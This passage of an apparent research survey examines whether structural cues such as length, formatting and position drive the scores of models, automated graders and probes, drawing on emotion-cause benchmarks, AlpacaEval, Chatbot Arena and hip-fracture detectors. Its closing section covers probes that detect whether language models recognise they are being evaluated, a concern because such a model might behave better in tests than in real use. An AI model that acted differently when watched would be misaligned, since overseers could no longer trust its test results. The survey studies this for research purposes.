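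Most of the nearby non-causes pair a turn with itself. A self-pair has a distance of 0, and every other pair has a distance of at least 1. The group's average distance rounds to 0.3, so it is below 0.35, and at least 65% of the group, or 968 pairs, must be self-pairs. The high word overlap fits this, since a turn shares all its words with itself.

ConvECPE's test set has 1,623 turns, of which 518 are their own cause, so about 1,105 self-pairs aren't causes. If the group includes all of them, its other 384 pairs have an average distance of about 1.2 and an average overlap of about 0.15, which is plausible for neighbouring turns.

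Only about 721 of the 1,105 self-pairs involve an emotional turn, so at least about 247 of the 968 must be neutral turns paired with themselves, with no emotion to explain.

The stress test therefore mostly measures whether a model can detect that a turn doesn't contain the cause of its own emotion. That is reasonable to test, but it is different from testing whether the model mistakes a nearby turn for the cause because it repeats a few words. Self-pairs are also more likely to be causal, since about 32% of the turns in the test set contain their own cause, compared with roughly 10% of all pairs. A model could reasonably give a pair a score of 0.32 just because it is a self-pair, which is close to the average of 0.30 here. The match may be partly a coincidence, because Pan and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which tends to raise scores.

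The average score of 0.14 for distant causes is also hard to interpret without scores for distant non-causes. If those are near zero, the models are detecting distant causes despite giving them low scores.

### A stronger model on the same conversations

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison for a different model in *Generation or Judgement?*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to answer a yes/no question about one pair of turns at a time, given the whole conversation. They ran it once on ConvECPE's 31 test conversations, pairing every turn with itself and every other turn. The table shows how often it answered "yes".

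| Candidate's position | True causes | Non-causes |
|---|---|---|
| The target or one of the four turns before it | 86.8% of 1,666 | 42.7% of 6,139 |
| Anywhere else, including after the target | 30.5% of 249 | 0.5% of 86,293 |

This model also accepts nearby non-causes more often than distant causes, as in the stress test. But it accepts nearby causes about twice as often as nearby non-causes, and distant causes about 60 times as often as distant non-causes. A model can therefore produce the order that Pan and colleagues found and still separate causes from non-causes at both ranges.

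Some of this separation may still come from distance, since causes also tend to be closer to the target within each row of the table, but distance is unlikely to explain all of it. When Feng, Wang and colleagues limited the candidates to nearby turns, the model reached an F1 of 57.5, well above the 47.4 from distance alone, though the labels differed slightly. The models that Pan and colleagues probed scored 37 to 38.

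Structure nonetheless predicts the stronger model's answers very well. Based on the counts in the table, a probe whose only feature is whether the candidate is in the first row would have an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a gold-label audit using the same feature. The probe's AUC would be 0.91 among non-causes and 0.70 among causes. These figures are so high partly because the whole conversation supplies tens of thousands of distant pairs that are easy to reject. A model that makes good use of the content can therefore produce a high AUC, even with the gold label fixed.

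### Matched pairs and removed turns

Pan and colleagues also matched each context pair with a "neither" pair on distance, original yes/no label, speaker relation, target emotion, candidate length, word overlap and dialogue type. The yes/no models scored the context pairs 0.020 to 0.023 higher on average. The models trained on the three roles gave the context pairs a 0.040 to 0.050 higher probability of being context.

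Pan and colleagues take the small gaps to mean that the models retain only a weak signal for context once the obvious cues are equal. The gaps also suggest that the models respond to something other than the matched features, most likely the content.

Both pairs in each match have the same original label, so a yes/no model that reproduced those labels perfectly would show no gap in its answers. A small gap is therefore not a failure for the yes/no models. The gap is more informative for the role-trained models, which learned from labels that distinguish context from "neither", and their gap of 0.04 to 0.05 is poor. This is consistent with the results of the model with text, audio and video, which labels only 21% of context pairs correctly and 69% as "neither".

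The study doesn't compare causes with non-causes that have the same distance, overlap and emotion tags, which would have been the most useful comparison for interpreting the probe. If the models scored true causes well above these matched non-causes, they would have to be using something other than those features. The gold label is nearly redundant in the probe, which suggests that the gap would be small for these four models.

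Pan and colleagues carried out one intervention, in which they removed the candidate turn from the input and measured how far the model's score fell. With the yes/no models, the score fell further for causes than for context pairs. The outputs therefore depend on the candidate, and more so when it is a real cause, which supports their view that the models don't ignore the dialogue. But removing a turn also removes its length and its word overlap with the target, so the result can't separate the effect of content from that of structure.

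## Predicting the scores of automated graders

Researchers use the outputs of some models to measure the quality of text. Text-quality metrics rate machine-written summaries and chatbot replies, language-model judges decide which of two answers is better, and reward models learn to score answers as people would. If a grader's scores depend on structure, a developer can raise them just by making answers longer or adding bullet points.

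Studies in this area predict a judge's verdicts, the scores of a metric or reward model, or the human labels that researchers use to test graders. Studies that predict the human labels audit those labels, not any grader.

### Essay length and copied text

This problem appeared in essay-scoring programs well before it did in language models. A comparison of commercial programs concluded that the best ones matched human markers. In *When "the State of the Art" Is Counting Words* (2014), Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, reanalysed the data and argued that the programs gave far too much weight to essay length. Human markers also tend to favour longer essays, so a program that rewards length can agree with them quite well. Perelman and a group of students also built a program that generates nonsense essays, and commercial scoring programs gave those essays high marks.

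*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) reports a similar pattern in metrics for summaries of news articles. FactCC and DAE are neural networks that rate whether a summary is faithful, meaning consistent with the article. The paper compares the two networks' scores with human ratings of summaries from 16 systems, and with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

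| Metric | With human ratings | With density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC. A metric that reproduced the human ratings exactly would therefore correlate with density at only about 0.4, far below DAE's 0.76. So DAE's errors must also correlate with density, unless noise makes up about three-quarters of the variance in the human ratings, enough to explain the whole gap.

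Metrics for chatbot replies had the same problem. On one dataset, the best of three metrics correlated 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with the length of the reply.

Copying is a safe way to avoid made-up claims, so density is evidence of faithfulness when some systems copy much more than others. It is less useful for comparing systems that all write in their own words. Durmus and colleagues therefore picked the systems with an average faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30, a group that included the best systems of the time. They checked how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as the human raters.

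| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs within the abstractive, faithful group |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New metric that avoids density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Within this group, density and both older metrics did worse than guessing. This could be because the older metrics mostly follow density, but it could also be because these systems are close in quality and therefore hard to rank. Durmus and colleagues trained the new metric with a penalty on any internal information that could predict density. It scored 59.2% on the same comparisons, against 27.7% for a version of FactCC that used the same underlying language model. Difficulty can't account for that difference, so reliance on copied text was probably a large part of the problem.

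### Subtracting length from a judge's verdicts

AlpacaEval compares chatbots with a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads both answers and estimates the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Developers could raise it by making their models wordier.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. Slightly simplified, it is:

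P(chatbot preferred) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · d)

The logistic function converts the total into a probability, as in any logistic regression. The terms are:

- θ is the chatbot's strength relative to the baseline.
- Δ is the chatbot's answer length minus the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of this difference.
- φ is the weight on length. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional word matters less when the gap is already large.
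- *d* is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly the chatbot's results vary with it.

Without θ and ψ, this would be a feature-only probe of the judge with length as its one feature. The length-controlled win rate comes from setting Δ to zero:

100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ · d)

For example, suppose a chatbot is exactly as strong as the baseline (θ = 0), difficulty plays no role and φ is 1. The judge prefers the chatbot's answers 68% of the time if they are one standard deviation longer, and 72% of the time if they are two standard deviations longer. Removing the length term brings the win rate back to 50%.

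To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Win rate (concise / standard / verbose) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral but leaves a 12-point range for Claude 2.1. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, since a model that answers in as few words as possible can leave out something useful. Length control also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

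Subtracting the length term also removes the effect of anything correlated with length, including quality. The regression estimates φ separately for each chatbot, from how its results vary between instructions where it writes more and those where it writes less. If a chatbot writes more about subjects it knows well, φ will include some of the effect of that knowledge, and the correction will remove it.

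A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting short the answers that a model does badly on. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. Developers can still influence the score in other ways. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the target length in its instructions.

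The measure remains in use. Yin, Liang and colleagues call it their most important AlpacaEval metric in *PiKa* (2025, revised 2026), a paper on training data for chatbots.

### Style control for human votes

In Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings by giving each model a strength β:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

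Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which first appeared in August 2024 as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), added style to this regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four *z* terms are differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. The length term is the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). The ranking uses only the β values. Unlike in AlpacaEval, each style coefficient is the same for all models and the target is a human vote, so the coefficients describe the voters rather than an automated judge.

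Length had by far the largest coefficient. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues caution that the analysis is observational. On a reasoning question, for example, a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena later added emoji counts and the answers' emotional tone, and similarly warned that a positive tone may go with better answers.

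Style control is now common on such leaderboards. Chatbot Arena published both raw and style-controlled rankings in July 2026, and Compar:IA, the French government's equivalent, applies style control by default. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA on 116 models, counting only the text a user saw before voting. For each feature, the table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

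| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Length | not fitted | not fitted | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | not fitted | not fitted | +16.8% |

The effect of lists nearly disappears because answers with lists also tend to have bold text and more words. No single number in this table is the true effect of a feature. The effects on one vote are small, since 19% higher odds raise a 50% chance to only about 54%.

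Adjusting for all the features still moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Yet adding length and language to the formatting features raised the share of votes that the regression fits correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Small adjustments can presumably reorder models because many ratings are close together and each model formats its answers consistently.

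Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether the adjusted ranking is a better guide to ability by comparing it with tests that don't use votes. For the 38 models that also have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many benchmarks, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and controlling for everything lowered it to 0.635. The formatting-controlled ranking also had a lower correlation with each of six narrower benchmarks, though none of these differences was clearly significant. The index did not cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so this comparison can't show whether their large moves were improvements.

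### Predicting the labels that test judges

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the labels of benchmarks that researchers use to test judges. The predictor used answer length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short sequences of characters. Those sequences can reveal whole words, so this is not a pure test of structure. The predictor compared the two answers in each pair, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

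| Benchmark | Where its labels come from | Accuracy from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | how the designers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | how the designers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | how the designers built each pair | 54.7% |

RewardBench limited the length of its right answers to keep a preference for long answers from helping. According to Chen and colleagues, this reversed the cue instead of removing it, so choosing the shorter answer is now right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench does better because it presents every pair in three different styles.

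Showing a predictor both answers instead of one makes the labels no easier to predict on average, or only slightly, and makes them harder to predict on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues report that predictability looks much lower with one answer at a time, but their one-answer values are kappas, while the table gives accuracies for pairs. The one-answer kappas for these four benchmarks are between 0.20 and 0.30, and the paired accuracies convert to kappas of 0.10 to 0.35.

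These audits cover the benchmarks' gold labels, which can favour short answers even when the judges' own grades barely depend on length. In a separate part of the study, seven judges graded single sentences for overclaiming, and the correlation between a sentence's length and its grade was only 0.03 to 0.11. Chen and colleagues also cite an audit of 21 judges that found almost no bias towards long answers.

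*Opening LLM Judges* also predicts human labels, but uses the result to forecast how much activation probes will improve on judges' verdicts. For each of eight benchmarks, the study measured how accurately a classifier given only the answers' lengths could predict which answer people preferred. It then trained activation probes on 50 judges to predict the same labels, and measured how much more accurate the probes were than the judges' verdicts. The classifier's accuracy and the probes' advantage had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The advantage was only 2 points on JudgeBench, where length predicts 52% of labels, and 28 points on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where length predicts 80%.

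The LLMBar items pair a good answer with a worse one that looks better on the surface. The shorter answer is the better one in about 80% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would have been right in about 20%. The judges were right in 45.6%, so they were not simply choosing the longer answer.

Part of the 0.90 may come from length, because a judge's activations contain information about length and a probe trained on labels that length predicts will tend to use it. When the study removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, its best probe's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 84.6% to 68.6%. That is still far above the 50.7% it got with shuffled labels, so the activations also contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect.

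One of the eight length figures is hard to reconcile with other work. *Opening LLM Judges* reports that length alone predicts 96% of labels on RewardBench 2, but Chen and colleagues got only 62.4% with many more features. The two studies probably selected or paired the answers differently. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 whichever benchmark is left out, so it doesn't depend on this figure.

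### Length and reward scores

A feature-only probe of a reward model can predict its score directly. Yin and colleagues used a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to pick the best of five answers to each prompt in their training set. On a sample of 5,000 prompts, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.31, so length accounts for about 10% of the variance in scores. The reward model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference.

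They conclude that length is not the main factor in the scores, which seems right. The 30.8% is more useful than the correlation because it compares answers to the same prompt. The correlation pools all prompts, and some prompts may lead to answers that are both longer and higher-scoring.

*One Bias After Another* tested the same reward model and four others on school maths problems. A language model expanded correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result. The paper then measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one of about 184 words. A reward model whose scores depended only on correctness would do equally well with the short and long versions.

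All five models showed a significant length effect, but in different directions. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, performed at chance when the correct answer was short and usually preferred the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

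A reward model could penalise padding in this way and still score longer answers higher in ordinary data, because longer answers there often have more content. A weak positive correlation like the 0.31 in *PiKa* therefore doesn't even show whether length raises or lowers the score when the content stays the same.

### When structure is part of a good answer

A grader should sometimes favour longer or more structured answers. Instructions are easier to follow as a numbered list, and a full answer to a hard question takes more words than a partial one. A grader that prefers such answers may be grading correctly, even if a feature-only probe predicts its scores well.

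In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested this with two sets of answer pairs and five judges from 2024 and 2025. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, typically almost three times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In another 25, a complete answer was paired with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The middle column below gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

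| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer | Correct on cut answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 88–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 88–100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 88–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 88–100% |

On the cut answers, a probe given only length would predict at least 88% of each judge's verdicts, even those of Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter answer when the extra words added little. The judges had good reason to prefer the longer answer here, but the same probe accuracy on the expanded pairs would be a sign of bias.

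Soumik also tested whether the judges preferred formatted text, using pairs with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. The judges saw each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first answer. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. That preference could be justified if readers find formatted text clearer, so two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

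Soumik concludes that the judges' preference for Markdown is a bias and not a response to better readability. This is convincing for the judge that chose Markdown in 29 of the 30 pairs (97%). The judge at 73% chose it in 22 pairs, and with so few pairs, the difference from 57% could easily be due to chance. Two people also can't represent all readers. But the much larger French study supports the conclusion, since voters there had only a mild preference for bold text. The study also suggests that the value of formatting depends on the task. Bold text was positively associated with winning for explanations, summaries and advice, but not for translations, where it has no obvious use.

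We can't tell from the French data how much of this mild preference is about quality. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that formatting may sway voters on its own, in which case style control removes a bias. Stronger models may also organise their answers better, and then style control removes part of what makes them good. Models that format more have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), but those ratings come from the same votes. The association with bold text was also much weaker in longer conversations (3.1% higher odds) than after a single exchange (15.8%). People may pay less attention to formatting as they read more, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

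Even where structure is a good sign of quality, it may stop being one when developers optimise for the grader. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that fell furthest in AlpacaEval's rankings under length control were open-source models trained on preference data. They suggest that these models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's preference for long answers. A grader that weights length correctly for ordinary answers can therefore overweight it once models learn to pad.

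## Tests on data matched for structure

A matched test compares a model's outputs on positive and negative items that are alike in observable structure. If the model still scores the positives higher, it must be using something besides the matched variables. Pan and colleagues ran this test on context pairs, and Ding and Kejriwal's position-balanced retest was a looser version. Matching is much older in medicine, where researchers compare patients who have a disease with similar patients who don't. A study of hip X-rays is one of the most useful examples for machine learning.

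### How matching works

1. Choose the variables. They should be ones that predict the gold label, which a gold-label audit can identify.
2. Pair each positive item with the most similar negative item that is still available.
3. Check the remaining imbalance, for example by rerunning the audit on the matched items. Its AUC should be close to 0.5. Significance tests are a poor check, because a small matched set can hide a large imbalance.
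4. Re-score the unchanged model. The researcher recomputes the AUC from the stored outputs on the matched items, and compares it with the AUC on an equally large set with randomly chosen negatives.

With several variables, step 2 needs a single measure of similarity. Gower's method scales the difference on each variable to between 0 and 1, then averages these differences. Suppose the ages in a dataset span 80 years, and two patients of the same sex are aged 70 and 78 and have X-rays from different scanners. They differ by 0.1 on age, 0 on sex and 1 on scanner, so their dissimilarity is 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37.

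For one variable, a simpler alternative to pairing is to sort the items into bins, such as ranges of length, and draw equal numbers of positives and negatives from each bin. This usually keeps more items but leaves some differences within each bin.

In the invented benchmark of short and long items, matching on length keeps 100 items of each kind (short "yes", short "no", long "yes" and long "no"). The AUCs below measure how well each model's answers separate the gold labels, not how well a probe predicts those answers.

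| Model | AUC, all items | AUC, matched items |
|---|---|---|
| A: always right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: 10% random errors | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C: copies the length cue | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| D: copies the cue on half of items | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| E: uses only content, fails on half of the items that go against the cue | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The test shows that C has no ability beyond the cue and that D and E use content, since their scores stay well above 0.5. But it doesn't distinguish D from E, so a drop in score may reflect harder items rather than reliance on the cue.

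Researchers also have to decide how closely to match the data. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared two question-answering systems, GADMEC and Greedy, using a language model as the judge. On computer science questions, GADMEC won 57.4% of all comparisons, but 50.0% of those where the answers differed in length by at most 200 characters and 44.8% where they differed by at most 50. On materials science questions, its win rate stayed between 54.8% and 58.9% at every limit. Length therefore seems to explain GADMEC's advantage in computer science better than its advantage in materials science, though the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for the 50.0% win rate runs from about 40% to 60%.

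### A fracture detector that failed

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained an image model on hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% of the X-rays had a reported fracture. The hospital records also included patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls) and hospital-process variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

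The hospital-process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the patient variables and 0.78 for the image model. Adding the image to the hospital-process variables didn't raise the AUC.

Similar image models could also recover those variables from the images, identifying the scanner with an AUC of 1.00 and priority orders with an AUC of 0.79. The fracture model could therefore have worked by recognising which scanner took the picture and how urgent the case was, though these results don't show that it did.

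To find out whether it did, Badgeley and colleagues compared the 207 fracture X-rays in the test set with four sets of controls, or X-rays without a fracture. For three of the sets, they used Gower's method to pick the closest available control for each fracture. The counts in the table come from the study's 2018 preprint, in which they set a separate cut-off for flagging a fracture in each set, though the four were nearly equal.

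| Controls matched on | AUC | Fractures flagged | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The model and the fracture X-rays are the same in every row, and the model flags about three-quarters of the fractures each time. But the share of controls it wrongly flags rises from 23% to 63% when their records resemble those of fracture patients, which is almost as high as the rate for real fractures.

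The random controls show that shrinking the test set from 5,970 X-rays to about 400 did not by itself reduce performance (0.78 against 0.77). The second row shows that partial matching can miss a problem, since a researcher who matched only on age and sex, the obvious variables, would have found nothing wrong.

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the patient and hospital-process variables were the main source of the model's predictions. As with model E, difficulty could explain some of the drop, because an older patient who has just had a fall may have an X-ray that is harder to read. But a model that can detect fractures should stay somewhat above chance on harder images, and this one was barely above it. The 95% confidence interval for the last AUC runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so any remaining ability was weak at most.

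The result is weaker evidence about fracture detectors in general, because this model was unusually likely to fail. It shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, described it using a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced that description to the ten components that varied most between X-rays. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so much of what the model received was information about the equipment. Badgeley and colleagues chose these simplifications so they could train and compare many models quickly.

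### A fracture detector that passed

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on predictions from a model that Gale and colleagues had built with X-rays from emergency patients in Adelaide, Australia. The model's AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls.

So matching doesn't necessarily destroy a fracture detector's performance. The Adelaide model had advantages that could explain the difference. A separate network first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, removing markings near the edge of the film, and the detector then processed the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The model also had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% and partly hand-checked labels. Fracture was also less strongly associated with hospital-process variables in Adelaide, so a shortcut would have helped less.

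But the "fully matched" test was weaker in Adelaide, because the records there contained fewer variables to match on. If the New York records had lacked the hospital-process variables, the most thorough test available would have given 0.67, and the model would have appeared to have some real skill. The Adelaide model might likewise be relying on a cue missing from the records there.

Such a cue is unlikely to account for the whole result. All the New York hospital-process variables together reached an AUC of 0.89, so a model would need far more predictive cues to reach 0.99 without detecting fractures. The Adelaide model probably does detect fractures, but the test can't exclude a smaller contribution from unrecorded cues, which would be hard to see when the AUC is already 0.99.

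### Length and anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how much an input differs from a reference set of normal inputs. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested four such scores that use the internal states of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Some track a text's trajectory, which is how its representation changes from one layer to the next. A good score should be higher for spam than for ordinary text messages, and higher for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) than for harmless prompts.

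The anomalous texts were also longer than the normal ones, averaging 2.3 times the length for spam and 3.3 times for jailbreaks. Saghir divided the texts into ten length bins, drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin that contained both, and averaged the results over five random draws. The two groups' average lengths then differed by no more than 3%.

| Score | Jailbreak, all | Jailbreak, matched | Spam, all | Spam, matched |
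|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| CED-1C | 0.839 | 0.626 | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Input-TV | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.528 | 0.805 |

Input-D²H has the best AUC on spam before matching and the worst afterwards. Input-TV's AUC rises from near chance to 0.805, probably because differences in length had been lowering it. A researcher who chose a spam detector from the unmatched results would have picked the wrong one, at least for messages of similar length.

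That last condition matters because the matched spam test for the trajectory radius kept only 30% of the usable messages. Very short normal messages and very long spam were excluded because they had no counterparts, though a real filter has to handle them. Saghir therefore treats the drop on the matched data as a sign of sensitivity to length differences and sample makeup, not as the causal effect of length. In the jailbreak data, the harmless prompts and jailbreaks still came from different sources after matching on length.

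Features can carry information about the classes even when a score computed from them has a matched AUC near or below 0.5. On a set of hateful and ordinary tweets, the trajectory radius got a matched AUC of 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine features got 0.644. The trajectory radius treats tweets further from the normal reference point as more anomalous, but the hateful tweets were more tightly clustered than the ordinary ones, so many of them were closer to that point.

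### Close matches and small samples

Closer matching removes more of the cue but also discards more data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) studies whether Qwen3-0.6B's activations distinguish reasoning problems from factual questions. In the first version of the dataset, the maths problems were so much longer that length alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.994. Pairing problems with questions of nearly identical length left only 20 examples.

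Nabi then pooled four datasets with 97,477 distinct items and matched in bins of ten tokens, which produced 400 examples. The AUC for predicting the group from length fell from 0.994 to 0.66, a large improvement that still left some imbalance.

Word choice was a bigger problem. A classifier that used only the words in each item scored 0.991, compared with 1.00 for an activation probe. Because the two groups differ in vocabulary, the probe's score is weak evidence that the model represents reasoning differently from recall. The groups could hardly be matched on vocabulary as well, since maths problems and trivia questions naturally use different words.

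### Prompt format and evaluation awareness

Safety researchers want to know whether language models can tell when they are being tested, because a model that can might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Much of the evidence for this evaluation awareness comes from activation probes rather than feature-only probes, but structure can mislead activation probes too. Researchers usually train activation probes to separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages, and benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four lettered options.

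*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used four groups of prompts to separate format from context. The first group was ordinary benchmark questions, and the second was ordinary chat messages selected to match those questions in length. For the third, a language model rewrote chat messages as benchmark-style questions. The fourth consisted of opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue understanding, which come from an evaluation but look like conversation. The table gives the share of each group that two probes of Llama-3.1-8B classified as "evaluation".

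| Prompts | Intended answer | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, tracked the format almost perfectly. It responded to the benchmark layout rather than to formality, since rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone without that layout had almost no effect on its output.

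Training on all four groups removed the link between format and label, and the new probe gave the intended answer nearly every time. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying context. That is possible, but the training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so the probe could instead have learned to recognise each source. An opening line from MuTual contains little on its own to suggest a test, so the 100% result on those lines seems more likely to reflect their style or length than the model's awareness of being evaluated.

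*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provided a better check by training probes on a different dataset and testing them on Devbunova's prompts. For ten Gemma models, the AUC at the best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75. This suggests that some signal remains when format no longer predicts the label, but Nayan and colleagues picked the best layer using the test results, which inflates the figures. The average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. When they asked 32 models directly whether the prompts were tests, the best AUC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508 on these prompts, compared with 0.676 on ordinary transcripts.

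They also report a much stronger result, in which a probe of Gemma 2 9B kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. They infer that the rewrites changed the model's answers without destroying its internal representation of the context. However, the rewrites added the same instructions to every prompt, so the original format differences remained. Noël (2026) points out in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that the test items in that dataset are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests, and found that surface form alone largely separates them.

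Another approach is to train the probe on matched pairs of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs with the same style, length and topic, differing only in whether the wording suggested a test or ordinary use. It argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël's results cast doubt on this. Noël wrapped identical task text in 36 combinations of test and deployment wording and built a probe from each. On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 when only the deployment wording changed. The choice of wording therefore determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware, even though the tasks were identical.

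Even the word "test" can be an unmatched cue. Abdelnabi and Salem reported 95.1% accuracy for a probe that detects test awareness in a model's written reasoning. *PRISM* (2026) reached 96.5% on the same data by counting words, with "test", "hypothetical" and "testing" among the strongest predictors. The probe may still detect something deeper than word choice, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it does.

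More recent probes do much worse on a harder target. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested probes that predict when a model will output a marker of evaluation awareness. Earlier probes had median AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, and the best new one reached 0.661.

### When the matched variable is real evidence

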